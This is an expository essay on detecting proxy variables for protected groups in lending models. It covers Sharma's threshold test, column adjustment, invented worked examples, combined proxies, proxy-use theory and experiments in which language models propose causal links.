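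Readers usually can't tell from column names how a label was produced. In German Credit, the target records whether borrowers repaid. The names don't show that the bank had already rejected other applicants, whose outcomes nobody could observe, or that the sample has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank normally had. A model trained on this table without a correction would overestimate how often borrowers default, even if every label were accurate.

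*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan et al., 2023) identifies five sources of bias in target variables and recommends that researchers state and check their assumptions about the target. A tool that recommends targets could ask the user who recorded the outcome, which people have no recorded outcome, and what decisions came before the outcome. In COMPAS, the police and the jail recorded the outcome, but the column name "two_year_recid" does not show this.

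## Proxy screening in lending: what names suggest and only data can show

The cost column in the hospital data had an accurate name and was still a harmful target. The names of input columns can also be misleading, because a column with a harmless name may give a lending model information about which applicants belong to a protected group.

American lenders have screened for such proxies for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending and found that methods vary widely between firms. Institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", presumably to separate variables a model may use from those that need review and those it may not use. Staff draw up the lists using their own judgement and ad hoc checks for correlation.

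A language model that picks out sensitive columns could help with the judgement. It can connect a word with a group, as GPT-3.5 did with "headscarf", but it can't tell from a column's name how many people with a given value belong to that group.

### Measuring what a column reveals

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a consistent test to replace the ad hoc checks. Sharma works for the online lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

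The test takes one column and one group at a time. It sorts people by their value in the column, or into ranges if the column is numeric, and finds the value or range with the highest share of group members. If Z = 1 means membership and R is a value or range of column X, the column counts as a proxy when

max over R of P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T.

The threshold T depends on the size of the group, because a fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for a small group than for a large one. Sharma instead fixes B, the factor by which a value must raise the odds that someone belongs to the group. If π is the group's share of all applicants,

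T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. The lender chooses B, and could use two values of it to divide columns into low, medium and high risk, much like the coloured lists.

Sharma uses the highest share because an average can hide a small pocket of group members. In one simulated column, about 86% of the people in one range belonged to the group, compared with 20% overall, yet the correlation between the column and the group was only 0.02.

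These are some of the results for the Adult data with B = 19:

| Value | People | Group | Share in group | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | 19,716 | Men | 100% | 97.5% | Yes |
| Marital status: married, living with spouse | 22,379 | Men | 88.9% | 97.5% | No |
| Occupation: private household service | 242 | Women | 94.2% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Native country: Haiti | 75 | Black | 96.0% | 66.8% | Yes |
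| Native country: "South" | 115 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 95.7% | 37.9% | Yes |
| Native country: Dominican Republic | 103 | "Other" race | 20.4% | 13.7% | Yes |

To allow for chance, the test compares the lower end of a confidence interval with the threshold, so a small category needs a share somewhat above the threshold.

The result for "husband" is easy to guess from the name, but the others are harder. Only one occupation passes the threshold for either sex, and it covers 242 of nearly 49,000 people. The value "South" presumably means South Korea, which is hard to tell from the word alone. The Dominican Republic is flagged even though four in five people born there are not in the group, because the group is so rare elsewhere in the table.

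Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on B. Being married is not a proxy for being male at B = 19, but it would be at B = 3, the value Sharma uses in another experiment.

### Changing a column instead of removing it

If a lender removes a flagged column, the model also loses whatever the column says about repayment. Sharma's alternative is to adjust each person's value using the other columns:

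adjusted value = original value + g(other columns).

The function g learns to make the column reveal less about the group while changing the values as little as possible. It needs the group labels during training but not when the lender assesses new applicants.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. Education counted as a proxy for "some other race" at B = 3. That group made up 11.7% of people overall but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold. The table shows how much each version of the column improved the income model's AUC compared with leaving education out.

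| Version of the education column | Highest share in group | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted slightly | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted more strongly | 16.1% | 0.0079 |

The stronger adjustment kept 77% of the gain, while random noise removed most of it and hid the group less well. In simulations where the proxies strongly predicted the outcome, the adjusted columns all passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the gain.

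The adjustment has a serious weakness, however, because the income model also receives the columns that g used to calculate it. A flexible enough model could learn to subtract g and recover the original values. Although the adjusted column reveals less about the group by itself, all the columns together contain exactly as much information about the group as before.

### An invented false alarm and an invented miss

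The lender in this example and its numbers are invented. It has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from an ethnic minority, and its table includes the columns "postcode_area" and "referral_code". Someone judging by the names would probably put the first on the red list and the second on the green list.

| postcode_area | Applicants | Minority applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 84 | 21% |
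| Centre | 350 | 70 | 20% |
| South | 250 | 46 | 18% |

| referral_code | Applicants | Minority applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The lender operates in one town where the minority lives in every area, so the postcode reveals almost nothing about ethnicity. Flagging it is a false alarm, and removing it could make the model less accurate for no benefit. Code 3 stands for a community organisation that refers its members to the lender. It raises the odds of minority membership by a factor of 36, well above 19, so leaving the column on the green list is a miss. A model trained on this table could treat those 100 people differently without receiving their ethnicity.

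It was still reasonable to suspect postcodes, because the same column could become a strong proxy if the lender expanded to a segregated city. The lender would then have to repeat the test. A description of the codes would have given a language model a fair chance of identifying the missed proxy.

### Two weak columns that identify a group together

Suppose the same invented table records whether applicants work at night and whether their employer pays them weekly. One large employer in the town pays its night staff weekly, and most of those staff belong to the minority.

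| Applicants who | Number | Minority applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at night and get weekly pay | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Only work at night | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Only get weekly pay | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Do neither | 500 | 70 | 14% |

Of the 300 people who work at night, 110 (37%) belong to the minority, and the share is the same among people paid weekly. Both columns pass Sharma's test, even at B = 3, where the threshold for this group is 43%. But a model that uses both columns can pick out a set of applicants who are 90% minority.

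Sharma acknowledges that the test does not cover such combinations. Checking every pair is possible for a small table, but 30 columns make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

Ceccon and colleagues measure the combined effect by training a model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other columns. The AUC was 0.935 for gender in Adult, 0.794 for age in German Credit and 0.694 for race in COMPAS. Deleting the gender column from Adult therefore hides very little, because the other columns still predict gender well. This method measures how much information about the attribute remains, but it doesn't identify which columns carry it.

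Their experiments also suggest why strong proxies matter. When they relabelled every high-earning woman in Adult's training data as a low earner, the model became much worse at recognising high-earning women in the test data, and the gap between its recognition rates for high-earning men and women rose from 8 to 55 percentage points. A similar change to Black defendants' outcomes in COMPAS, where the proxies are weaker, left the corresponding gap about the same.

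### Housing, sex and repayment

In the German Credit dataset, the neutrally named "Housing" column may be a proxy for sex. Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021), in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*, report that it correlates positively with both "Sex" and "Risk", and that it becomes a proxy for sex if the correlation is strong. They don't state in the text how strong it is. The observation also relies on the dataset's "sex" column, which is faulty.

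Even with reliable data, finding that housing correlates with both sex and repayment would not show why it predicts repayment. It could do so because owning a home reflects a borrower's finances, or only because it indicates the borrower's sex. Sharma cites a Federal Reserve definition under which a column is a proxy only in the second case. To apply it, an analyst would compare the repayment rates of owners and renters among women, then among men. If owners repaid no more often than renters within either sex, housing would be a proxy. If they did repay more often, it would not be one under this definition, however closely it was linked to sex.

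Sharma's test would not use repayment data, and it would flag the housing column if one of that column's values revealed enough about sex. The two definitions can therefore give different results for the same column.

### When a correlated column is a fair reason

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) argues that association alone isn't enough. The paper looks for *proxy use*, which requires some step in a model's calculation to be strongly associated with the protected group and to influence the decision.

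They imagine a bank with applicants from four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white zip codes, it is using zip code as a substitute for race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, the decision still depends on zip code, but knowing whether an applicant's zip code qualifies tells you nothing about their race. The column's name and its association with race are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to look inside the model to tell whether the bank is discriminating.

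Proxy use can still be acceptable, so the paper's formal definition of discrimination includes a "normative judgment oracle", which stands for human experts deciding whether a particular use is appropriate. According to Datta and colleagues, American law did not consider voluntary attributes such as hairstyle to be proxies, even when they correlated closely with race. Business necessity could also excuse some uses.

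They found a borderline case in a table of 125 Japanese credit applicants. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which first split the applicants by whether they were unemployed. On their scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect proxy), this split had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the tree's final decisions. They suggest that a lender could defend the split because unemployment affects the ability to repay. One of the expert rules supplied with the same data refuses credit to unemployed, unmarried women, which would be much harder to defend.

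Credit scores raise the same issue on a larger scale. They differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes that lenders and reviewers have accepted them as legitimate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) argues that withholding every correlated variable often removes relevant and justifiable criteria. A measure of association can show how large the tradeoff is, but not whether greater accuracy justifies a burden on one group. A language model could list arguments on both sides, but Datta and colleagues assign the decision to people.

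### Letting a model propose and the data check

No published experiment appears to test whether a language model can identify proxies that can then be confirmed in the data. The closest research is on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) created artificial data with Adult's 15 columns and 28 known causal links. They compared two methods, one using only a language model, apparently GPT-4, and the other combining the model's answers with statistics.

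| Method | Links proposed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, asked about each pair | 69 | 33% | 81% |
| Language model combined with statistics | 17 | 79% | 46% |

The model alone found about 23 of the 28 links but added about 46 false ones, including a direct effect of age on income. The combined method avoided that error and found the direct effects of sex and race, but it missed more than half of all links.

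However, the statistics only helped choose which pairs to ask about. The model still decided whether each link existed, with no statistical check on its answers. Zanna and Sano also tuned the combined method and reported its best settings, which probably made it look better. The results suggest that data can reduce false alarms, but with considerably more misses.

In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini propose causal graphs from the names and descriptions of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. They used data only after that, estimating from 100 simulated rows how sex affected a cognitive test score along the proposed paths. In the reference graph, sex affects the score through brain volume.

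Across three ways of asking the model, 12 of 15 runs led to the wrong conclusion about sex. Eleven found no effect and one found an effect in the wrong direction. The method that produced the most accurate graphs overall led to the wrong conclusion in all five of its runs. In four of them, the final graph had no arrows leading from sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. A test that checks only the model's proposals can reject false ones, but it cannot find effects the model left out.

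There is little reason to accept this limitation for single columns. Sharma tested 12 Adult columns against every sex and race group, which takes little computation. A lender with the necessary data could do the same and use the language model for harder tasks, such as suggesting combinations of columns to test or working out what "3" means in a referral code. The model could also suggest groups the lender had not thought to check.

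### When the sensitive column is missing

All of these tests require data on who belongs to the group, and many lenders don't record race. They can estimate it from surnames and addresses, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in the Ally case, but errors in the estimates make proxies look weaker than they are.

In Sharma's example, half of all applicants belong to the group. The estimate gives every member a 90% probability of belonging and every non-member 10%. Suppose the true share of members among people with a certain value is 95%, exactly the threshold for B = 19. The estimated share will be

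0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

so the test will miss the proxy. Sharma's solution is to lower the threshold to 86%. The lender can calculate the correction only if it has a sample of people whose group it knows. The correction also assumes that the estimation errors are unrelated to the column under test. This fails for zip codes if the estimate itself uses addresses, and zip code is one of the columns a lender would most want to check.

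Surnames and addresses probably reveal little about some other attributes, such as disability. If a language model suggests that "phone_verified" may disadvantage deaf applicants, a lender without disability data can't test the suggestion. Similarly, the nine-column version of German Credit lacks the foreign-worker column needed to check a concern about the residency code in its "job" column.

Where the law allows, a lender could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer their demographic group, and keep the answers from the staff and models that make credit decisions. Until the lender has this data, a screening tool should list the suggested column as untested, because omitting it from the report would make it look as if it had passed.
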